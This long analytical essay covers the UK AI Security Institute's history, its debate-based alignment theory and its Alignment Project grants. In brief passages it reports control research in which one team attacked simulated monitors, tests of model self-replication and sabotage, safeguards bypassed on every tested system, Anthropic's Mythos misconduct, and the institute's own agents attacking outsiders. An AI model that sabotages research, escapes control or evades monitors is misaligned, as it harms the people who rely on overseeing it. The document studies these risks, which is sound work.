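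Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw again at the next level, his error falls to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, whereas under the old rules she would have won.

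However, the proof's upper bound on the computing Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice makes a few subclaims at a time.

The protocol also works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be flawed. When ε is ¼, the probability that the conclusion changes can therefore reach 1, which makes ρ equal to 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right can have a ρ of 100.

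Stability affects how well the protocol rewards honesty. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate d levels deep. If ρ is 4 and the debate has five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096. For a more delicate argument, the guaranteed reward could be too small to be useful in training. The protocol may then reject a correct argument because it cannot distinguish it from a false one of the same form. This is safer than accepting a false argument, but it may exclude much of the careful step-by-step reasoning that people would most want help with.

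The first version's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and repaired the error, and appear as co-authors on the version dated July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had expected to use this protocol in their safety case, so a company that relied on the first version would have had a serious flaw in its argument. The correction also supports the alignment team's belief that university theorists could help.

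### The Alignment Project

The institute launched its fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors would consider investing in companies that wanted to sell alignment technology.

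The fund has seven advisers. By the rough test used earlier for the institutes' leaders, only Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has a clear tie to the safety community, and Yoshua Bengio is again a borderline case. The others include Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner in computer science, and Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist.

In February 2026 the total rose to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and a shortlist of 101, so about one application in thirteen succeeded. Grants started at £50,000 and would average about £450,000 if the total were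 divided equally.

Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and several colleagues have since founded, rounds the sum up to £30 million. Only part of the money is public funding. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the official total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon are also partners.

These sums are large for the field but small by other standards. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the initial £15 million (about $20 million) with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the fund's partners, had already committed £59 million to a separate programme, Safeguarded AI.

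The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but it apparently did not take place. By August, after Irving had left, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme that year "unlikely", although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

### What the fund added to older agendas

Much of the fund's agenda would have been familiar to an alignment researcher in 2022. Scalable oversight already included debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. The last two date from 2018, and amplification, like debate, was an attempt to extend human judgement with AI help. UK AISI explained in the agenda's introduction that many of the questions were about debate and scalable oversight because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects, which is good evidence of Irving's influence. The institute added that the extra detail did not mean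 it considered them more important.

Recruiting outsiders also had a precedent. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of work he wanted to fund, Christiano expected to support subjects outside normal machine learning research and people with unusual backgrounds. He warned that the choice of topics would be biased towards those he considered important.

The fund also organised its questions by academic discipline. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* directs applicants to their own field. Complexity theorists can look for mathematical definitions of safety ideas that are still informal. The section *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks economists how incentives could lead strategic AI agents to behave well. *Learning Theory* covers why a model that does well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. The more practical *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests of work that people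 cannot easily check. Information theorists and cognitive scientists also have sections.

Some of the problems were new or stated much more precisely than before. One was whether mathematicians can turn an unstable argument into a stable one. Another concerned human judges who are wrong about a fixed share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. The alignment team wanted a form of debate that would detect when such errors could change the result, and report uncertainty instead of an answer.

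The institute adopted the safety community's problem and one of its best-known methods, but did not simply copy its priorities. In its announcement on LessWrong, The Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas that the community "currently underrates". *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

The official reasons for the work also differed. Christiano's list was explicitly about existential risk. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, mentioned serious risks to the public but also promised growth, better public services and skilled jobs. His department presented alignment as a way to remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", namely lack of trust. Either reason could justify funding the same research in complexity theory.

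### Whether a government should fund this theory

The best argument for public money is that AI companies do very little alignment theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this is because experiments have served them so well. But all their experiments use models that are not yet superintelligent, and methods that work on these may fail when people can no longer check the results. Researchers can use theory to study that situation before it arrives. In one small example, a simple mathematical model shows how the obfuscated arguments problem could affect future systems, even though today's models are not good enough to debate for more than a few turns.

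Companies also have little reason to pay for a proof that their rivals can use for free, which is the usual economic case for governments to fund basic science. The whole programme costs £27 million, including the companies' contributions, which is less than half of what the institute spends in a year. A negative result could be worth the money if it stopped a developer from relying on a method that cannot work.

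The main argument against this research is that the theorems may have little bearing on real AI systems. Resolution, which is continuing the research, hopes to prove its guarantees under simplifying assumptions rather than for neural networks, and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions. Nobody knows how close training must come for the guarantees to be useful. Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the honest strategy their theory predicts. In experiments, debate had helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges had much the same information.

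Safety engineers have a different complaint. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but neglected much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. The criticism fits arguments that a completed model lacks dangerous abilities. It is less fair to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the system, where to run it and how to keep correcting it. However, the sketch starts from one type of failure rather than a full survey of possible harms.

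Another risk is spending too much on one person's favourite idea. One commenter on the alignment team's agenda did not expect debate to work, but was glad that it led to smaller problems that would be useful to solve anyway. That is a reasonable defence of the fund, whose 60 projects were not limited to debate. Irving himself wrote that his field does not have "any single bet that is all that likely to work".

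Time may be the most serious difficulty. Academic grants take years to produce results, and in 2026 Irving thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, raised a similar doubt about whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry's growth. If Irving is right, many of the grantees will finish too late to affect the first such systems, but if superintelligence arrives a decade later than he expects, the fund may look like one of the institute's better investments. The government can justify spending £27 million without knowing which is true, but it would need more confidence in alignment theory before making it the main part of its plan for loss of control.

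Irving's team at UK AISI tried to bring more people into the field, but at Resolution he now plans to rely much more on AI systems to do the research. Theory suits these systems well because a computer can check a formal proof. But Resolution's founders point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A proof checker would probably have rejected the faulty theorem of 2025, but someone would still have had to work out a better definition of stability.

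## Whether the staff set the agenda: rival explanations and criticisms

UK AISI has acknowledged that its team's interests shaped the research questions about debate that it funds. It is harder to establish the wider claim that researchers from the safety community set the agendas of both institutes, because that depends on what governments would have done without them. If ministers and officials would have ordered much the same tests anyway, the researchers did not set the agenda, even though they carried it out.

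At least four other explanations could account for what the institutes do. If any of them were enough on its own, there should be evidence of it.

| Explanation | What should be true if it were enough on its own |
|---|---|
| Ministers had already chosen frontier risk | Official statements name extreme risks before the researchers arrive, and the researchers add little afterwards |
| Security agencies wanted cyber and biological testing | The programme stays close to threats the agencies already handle |
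| Companies offered access on their own terms | The institutes study only what companies are happy for them to study |
| Published research carried the ideas | Institutes without such staff run similar programmes |

Most of the evidence is British, because Britain hired more of these researchers and more is known about how it made its choices.

### Ministers chose frontier risk before most of the hires

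When the UK government announced its taskforce on 24 April 2023, it planned to spend the initial £100 million on foundation model infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* states ministers' aim of making the country a "global standard bearer for AI safety" but does not mention catastrophic risk.

A month later the emphasis had changed. On 24 May Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks and asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety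 published a statement making that comparison on 30 May, so either Sunak knew of it early or TIME's sources combined two conversations. On 18 June ministers made safety research "a key focus" for the coming months, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

The first recruits arrived over the summer, so the researchers the institute hired did not choose extreme risk as its subject. Rajkumar, who was already in the department, may be an exception. The Frontier AI Taskforce later credited him with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety, but it gave no examples, and his influence as an adviser is hard to separate from the prime minister's own interest.

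Others helped Sunak develop that interest, however. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Amodei, who was also at the May meeting, had co-written the first paper on debate. TIME found that Jess Whittlestone, formerly of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was working at a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and spending much of her time advising British officials. So people in or close to the safety community probably helped choose the subject, but as advisers and company executives rather than as staff.

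The ministers' choice also leaves much of the agenda unexplained. A prime minister who worries about existential threats still needs someone to decide what to measure. There is no sign that any minister asked for tests of self-replication or proofs about debate, and specialists supplied both.

### Security agencies had their own reasons to test

Both governments would very likely have tested models for cyber and biological risks even if no alignment researcher had joined the institutes. Intelligence agencies already dealt with hackers and with people who wanted to make biological weapons, so they had an interest in whether a chatbot could help either group. Three of the seven original members of the UK Taskforce's advisory board were security officials. In October 2024, the Biden administration told US AISI to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

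This explanation works much less well for loss of control. TIME, in its profile of Jade Leung, called the institute's tests for escaping human control "more speculative" than those for weapons and cyberattacks. Officials had earlier shown little enthusiasm for addressing this kind of risk. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people involved in governing emerging technologies, including British civil servants and staff of the US Congress and the United Nations. Scepticism was one of the four main themes in their answers. However, the interviews took place before ChatGPT, and some of those officials may have changed their minds since.

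Comparing the two institutes gives the staffing explanation some support. Britain and the United States are close allies with similar security interests, but only UK AISI, which had more alignment researchers, built a substantial programme on loss of control. US AISI left the risk out of its 2024 guidance for developers, although Biden's order had mentioned it.

But the American case also shows the limits of a single appointment. Few people had thought about loss of control for longer than Christiano, yet his institute gave it little attention. The institute had about a tenth of the British budget, a national security brief that predated him, and a parent agency that writes measurement standards. A person with the right background seems to matter only when the institution also gives them a team and the freedom to choose what to work on.

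### Companies controlled access to their models

In June 2023 Sunak announced that the leading companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. His officials had negotiated those words but not what they meant in practice. According to TIME, the officials then asked for the models' weights and the companies refused. A company that handed its most valuable property to one government would find it harder to refuse others. The officials realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

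The two sides still had to agree on who could watch the tests, because a company that saw them might train its model to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, UK AISI would not enter classified information into the models. Its testers used substitutes. For example, they asked for detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

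These terms limited how deeply the institute could look. Irving told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour were possible only inside the companies. Timing was another problem. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given Britain the early access it had requested to their newest models. The AI Security Institute wrote in the same month that it had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can engage for months without providing a model on time.

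UK AISI's work on control suggests that companies did not also decide what the institute studied, because it went beyond the protections they already used. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had any control protections in place when the research began, so one team of researchers had to simulate the defences while another attacked them. Redwood Research, an early partner of the Taskforce, had developed this approach in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of their own.

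Access and staffing also affect each other. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits UK AISI's hiring from DeepMind and other leading companies with helping to build trust. The New York Times reported that in April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The companies' access terms explain much about the institute's methods, but the staff probably helped to improve those terms.

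### How far the ideas spread without the people

Governments can learn about a risk by reading about it or talking to experts. While the Taskforce was hiring, GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts for a paper on frontier AI, who did not need civil service jobs to contribute. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China and the EU signed, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

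Other countries then set up their own institutes. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared seven institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that the British model had heavily influenced those in the United States and Japan. No institute outside Britain seems to have recruited alignment researchers on the same scale, so the others offer a rough test of what happens without so many of them.

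| Body | Loss of control or alignment in its work |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | One of four main risks in its 2025 code of practice for the most capable models |
| Canada's AI safety institute | A partner in UK AISI's Alignment Project |
| Japan's AI safety institute | No heading of its own among the ten in a 2024 guide to evaluation |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Too little public information to judge in 2024 |
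| China's standards committee TC260 | Self-replication and deception named in guidance, with no specific measures required |

The Chinese example is the clearest evidence that these ideas can spread through documents. TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI systems that deceive people or replicate themselves, in guidance that also covers ethnic discrimination and "incitement to overthrow the socialist system". But Araujo and colleagues note that companies do not have to do anything specific about the long-term risks.

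Europe went further. The AI Act of 2024 mentions models that copy themselves, in a passage that credits "international approaches" with identifying such risks, and the code of practice asks companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. This is strong evidence against the view that a government must employ alignment researchers before it will take up the subject. It is weaker evidence that written ideas are enough, because Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Canada is a similar case, since Bengio works in Montreal and part of the country's alignment funding went through a British programme.

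Without these hires, Britain's institute would probably have resembled Japan's, which has concentrated on guidelines for business and on matching them to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The comparison is imperfect because Japan may have chosen that emphasis first and then hired staff to suit it.

Published work therefore seems enough to get loss of control into a declaration or code. Experiments on it inside government, such as UK AISI's replication benchmark, are much rarer, and the best-documented examples come from the institute that hired the most specialists. That institute was also the best funded of the group for most of the period. Without a well-funded institute that lacked such specialists for comparison, nobody can separate the effect of its staff from that of its funding.

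### Research led by people from other backgrounds

The main example is Summerfield's work on societal impacts. The AI Security Institute now lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas. Summerfield's part of the institute helped produce one of its best-known results, a study of political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which Beaumont called the institute's first paper in *Science*.

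Hackenburg and colleagues published the study in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Across 707 political issues, participants talked with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. They also checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people had feared most, made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

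The study did not need a theory of AI takeover. The team included psychologists and political scientists, and its results matter for ordinary election campaigns. The study is good evidence that safety researchers did not set the whole agenda, though manipulation is also one of their traditional worries. UK AISI's autonomy category includes a model's ability to manipulate people as well as its ability to copy itself. Someone worried about either AI takeover or dishonest campaigning could have approved the project.

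### A small network with shared assumptions

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for experts who agree about causes, what counts as good evidence and what governments should do. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the idea to people who work on AI in general, and argued that their access to senior decision-makers made them more likely to be persuasive.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues examined how the safety community forms and spreads its views through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that the community recruits people and produces knowledge through practices that reinforce each other. A student might read its books, take its career advice, join an AI company and then judge new research by what forum users think of it. *Epistemic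 Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and says it found that community members rely heavily on trust and reputation and risk coming to think alike.

This method can show how members of a network come to agree, but not what a government would have done without them. Ahmed and colleagues largely assume that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to the community for solutions.

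*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers, excluding anyone with only one paper. More than 80% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. The division is real, but co-authorship measures academic work and would not capture a civil servant who reads both kinds of paper.

The community's own evidence has a similar limit. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports a survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their path. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) carried out the survey and pays for many such projects. The result supports the view that these projects supply people to the field, but it doesn't show whether those people then change policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI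 Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubted that anyone had settled that question.

Shared assumptions matter most if they are wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI agents would tend to seek power, one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI. It concludes that the case for such risk should be as strong as the policy interest it now attracts. That is a fair demand before a government passes a costly law, but it has less force against testing. A government can reasonably fund tests of whether models can replicate themselves or will sabotage research before philosophers agree on why they might do either.

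A small network could still design tests that confirm what its members expect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual community avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Irving saw "a dose of groupthink" in company safety teams too. UK AISI has brought in university theorists through the Alignment Project and released its testing software, Inspect, so that outsiders can use and criticise it. But outsiders could not correct many of the institute's findings because, as TIME reported in 2025, it often kept its results private for security and commercial reasons.

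### Whether present harms lost out

Long before the Bletchley summit, some people had lost state benefits because of AI errors or been refused asylum because of bad AI translations. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, criticised the summit for neglecting such cases in favour of threats to human existence hundreds of years away. The complaint about priorities was fairer than the one about timing, which was mistaken because the declaration singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and the summit's organisers expected trouble much sooner.

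Part of the dispute is about the word "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Research on biased hiring software would then count, but they argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers talk about their field. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized resources" that longtermism and effective altruism attract.

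Defenders reply that other bodies were already covering AI's wider social issues. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* points out that the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were working on them when the Bletchley summit took up extreme risks. Araujo and colleagues similarly argue that, within a single country, an agency that knows housing or medicine is better placed to deal with AI in its own field, while frontier models change so fast that they need a dedicated team.

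This division of labour makes sense only if the other agencies can do their share. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of specialists in evaluation and regulation and found that existing methods were particularly poor at assessing effects on minority groups. It wanted UK AISI to help regulators test finished products in the settings where people use them, because testing a general model reveals little about, say, an advice service built on it. Lending its engineers to regulators might have been an easy way for UK AISI to answer its critics.

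It is also uncertain whether alignment researchers caused the imbalance. An institute run entirely by security officials would probably have paid even less attention to bias, and UK AISI moved further from the subject in 2025, when security priorities were gaining influence. The staff may have made it easier for ministers to treat safety as separate from fairness, but ministers had their own reasons for doing so.

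### Closeness to the companies

Many of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees thought current evaluations suited companies better than the public or regulators. A company could show testers one version of a model and release another with different safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute also contrasted UK AISI with medicines regulators, which can refuse approval. *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, calls the new national institutes "light-touch" and out of proportion to the problem governments said they were addressing.

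*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes a similar tension in the philanthropic world that many of the staff came from, between making AI safer and helping leading companies build more capable systems in the name of safety. Moving to government eased that tension for Irving, but he still told TIME that the institute wanted to "preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid when all access was voluntary.

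People also move from government to the companies. *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a September letter from ACOBA, the British committee that reviewed such moves, covers a paid post for Sunak as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Two years earlier, he had negotiated with the company for access to its models. The appointment gives other ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they deal with, though it does not show that Anthropic influenced Sunak's decisions in office.

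Supporters of the institute accept that it depends on the companies but argue that the alternative is worse. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times. UK AISI has also published results unflattering to its partners, which a captured institute would probably have been less willing to do. It found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, and it publicly investigated the misconduct of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

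The critics' case is strongest on what UK AISI did not publish, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company ignored a warning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed remedy was a law that would let the government demand access to models and their training data, and block the release of unsafe models. With such a law, UK AISI would have less need to stay friendly with the companies, but it would still need specialists who could understand the models and data, and many of them would still come from the same companies and nonprofits.

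## The UK institute after the 2024 election: new name, new priorities and departures

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister. Starmer kept the institute, which a Conservative government had founded eight months earlier, along with its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its director, Ollie Ilott.

Starmer's main interest in AI was economic. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, recalls that Starmer repeatedly tied AI to his plans for growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for ministers in January 2025, advised them to keep supporting the institute and to expand it, although a government focused on growth might have seen safety testing as holding back business. Clifford was not a neutral judge, because he had been vice-chair of the Taskforce that became the institute.

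### The February 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department said the AI Security Institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study crime with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

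The department also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, both sensitive subjects in Washington. Three days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation and ideological bias in AI, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the closing declaration. The exclusions suggest that Kyle had the Americans in mind, though he did not present the new name as a gesture to them.

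Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. Supporters made the same case, according to Improve the News' *UK*, a short digest of reactions. They were mostly right about the technical programme, because the institute had been testing models for cyber and biological misuse since its first year, but they were less convincing about bias. The institute had apparently published little on bias, so ministers gave up less than their wording implied, but they also told future staff not to start working on it.

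The institute does not publish headcounts by team, so the evidence for which teams grew is indirect. Technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026. The control and alignment teams, which came out of Irving's Safety Case Team, grew mostly under Labour.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas. Three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) were mainly about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Two others, human influence and societal resilience, continued its earlier work on societal impacts. Fraud and child abuse, which were prominent in Kyle's announcement, were not listed as separate areas. Judging by this list, which is incomplete, the institute does not seem to have shifted its focus from catastrophic risks to crime.

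### Three directors and two prime ministers

Jade Leung rose furthest under the new government. In August 2025 Starmer made her his adviser on AI while she remained the institute's chief technology officer. Leung, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, now had direct access to the prime minister, but the institute was no longer her only job. When she stepped back a year later, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, praised her in a Cabinet Office statement for building the institute, for an AI deal with Ukraine and for the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

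Ilott also moved up, becoming interim director general for AI at DSIT, the institute's parent department. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced him as head of the institute. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the choice appeared to cement the focus on national security. Beaumont's official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents and running an AI research lab.

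MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* went further and called the appointment a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". The institute's record under Beaumont does not support the claim that it moved away from safety. While he was in charge, it published both of its studies of whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI research and awarded the first grants from the Alignment Project. Beaumont may have changed the institute's work with the intelligence agencies, which outsiders would not see, but he does not seem to have cut the research that safety researchers cared about most.

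In a ministerial reshuffle shortly before Beaumont's appointment became public, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, and Narayan took over responsibility for the institute. In July 2026, Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT. Most of its work on science and innovation went to the business department, but the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

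| | After the 2024 election | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| Parent department | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Jade Leung's posts | Chief technology officer | Chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser | Vice-chair and adviser to the AI Taskforce |

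Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott would run it. Its stated purpose is to set the government's AI strategy and pursue growth, prosperity and better public services. The official description does not mention risk, although Leung is a security adviser there.

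Ball worried that Burnham had split AI policy among so many departments that nobody would be able to grasp it. The business department now handles the adoption of AI by companies, for example, while the culture department runs a unit that builds AI tools for government. One consultant who works with officials had given up on getting anything done before September or October. But the move could help the institute. Ball points out that the Government Digital Service succeeded early on in modernising websites because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate. The institute needs other departments to act on its warnings, so it could benefit from the same support.

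UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August and Henry de Zoete became director. De Zoete had founded a company that helped people switch energy supplier, advised Sunak on AI, and played a key part in setting up the institute. Like de Zoete, the new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had helped build the institute under the Conservative government that Labour replaced. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's Research Unit, where he led the technical research and evaluation teams.

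Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She now combines her role in the institute and the AI Taskforce with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser on AI "in due course".

### Why work on catastrophic risk survived

This work may have survived because officials could describe it as security. A minister concerned about hackers and terrorists could support tests of whether a model can break into a computer, and the same tests are useful to someone who worries about a model escaping. The institute's organisation in 2026 fits this explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Current openings* page lists a single Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team, which combines a traditional security subject with one of the safety community's main concerns.

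The security label does not fully explain how the institute's research fared, however. Proofs about debate are among the institute's research least related to policing and counterterrorism, yet the government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, five months after the renaming. Kyle's department also had an economic case for the work, so officials had more than one acceptable way to describe it, which made it harder to cut.

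The rival explanation is that the institute had proved its worth. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call it highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it found in models before release and the nonprofits around the world that adopted its testing tools. From his experience inside the institute, Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that success in government is partly self-reinforcing, because officials who use their freedom to get results tend to receive more of it. He thought bureaucratic friction had fallen in many ways during his two years there.

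The dates are a problem for this account. The institute's best-known success, the rapid evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos, came in April 2026, so it cannot explain why ministers spared the work a year earlier. By February 2025 the institute had published joint tests of two models with its American counterpart and had little else that a minister would remember.

Irving's description of the period suggests that both explanations are partly right, at different times. When he joined, he argued that governments could give AI developers more safe and beneficial actions to choose from. He writes that the range of such actions "seemed to have contracted" over the next two years, but had recently "expanded enormously". He does not give dates or causes, but a contraction followed by a recovery is what one would expect if the security label protected the work in 2025 and results helped it grow in 2026.

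Events outside the institute probably mattered as much as either. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published by Byrne. He also said that in conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, some people had told him intervention was needed. Such warnings give a prime minister reason to value a team of specialists, even if its earlier work was unremarkable. The government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, two months after the institute published the report on its own agents attacking outsiders, an incident that a sceptical minister could have used as an excuse to cut the budget.

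Despite the institute's security label, the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham was openly about loss of control, including the possibility that AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the letter described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Alignment researchers had been making that argument for years. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham turned the argument into a principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and he called on other countries to adopt it.

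Burnham gave MPs three further principles to take into Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. Everyone should try to get as much benefit from AI as possible while preventing the dangers. The demand for independent checks would suit the institute well, but he called the principles the start of a conversation and did not announce a law.

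### Irving's departure

In May 2026, during this recovery, Irving announced that he was leaving because his family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called the institute his favourite job so far and said he would continue to advise it. Much of *Reflections on AISI* is an appeal to other senior researchers to apply for his post, which suggests that he did not leave in protest.

Irving left with a changed view of where research should happen. He writes that some of the institute's work is valuable because it takes place inside government, and some because the institute is "an independent research org full of talented people". Tests of unreleased models belong mostly to the first kind, since companies share such models with very few outsiders and ministers may need to act on the results. Alignment theory looks more like the second kind. A mathematician can work on a proof about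 debate outside government, so this was the part of the programme that could most easily move elsewhere.

Irving has also spoken more freely since he left. When 80,000 Hours asked him when AI developers should slow down, he answered "Now", adding that the right time had probably already passed. He thought agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to bring about a slowdown. A serving civil servant would have found it hard to say this in public while ministers were promoting AI as a source of growth.

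His interviewer, Tom Reed, had worked on pre-deployment testing at the institute before moving to GovAI and then to 80,000 Hours. Hogarth had recruited from organisations like these in 2023, and some of the institute's staff were now leaving for them.

### Resolution and its $160 million

In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and more of the team joined later. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop during training. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley and some researchers in London and Melbourne. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

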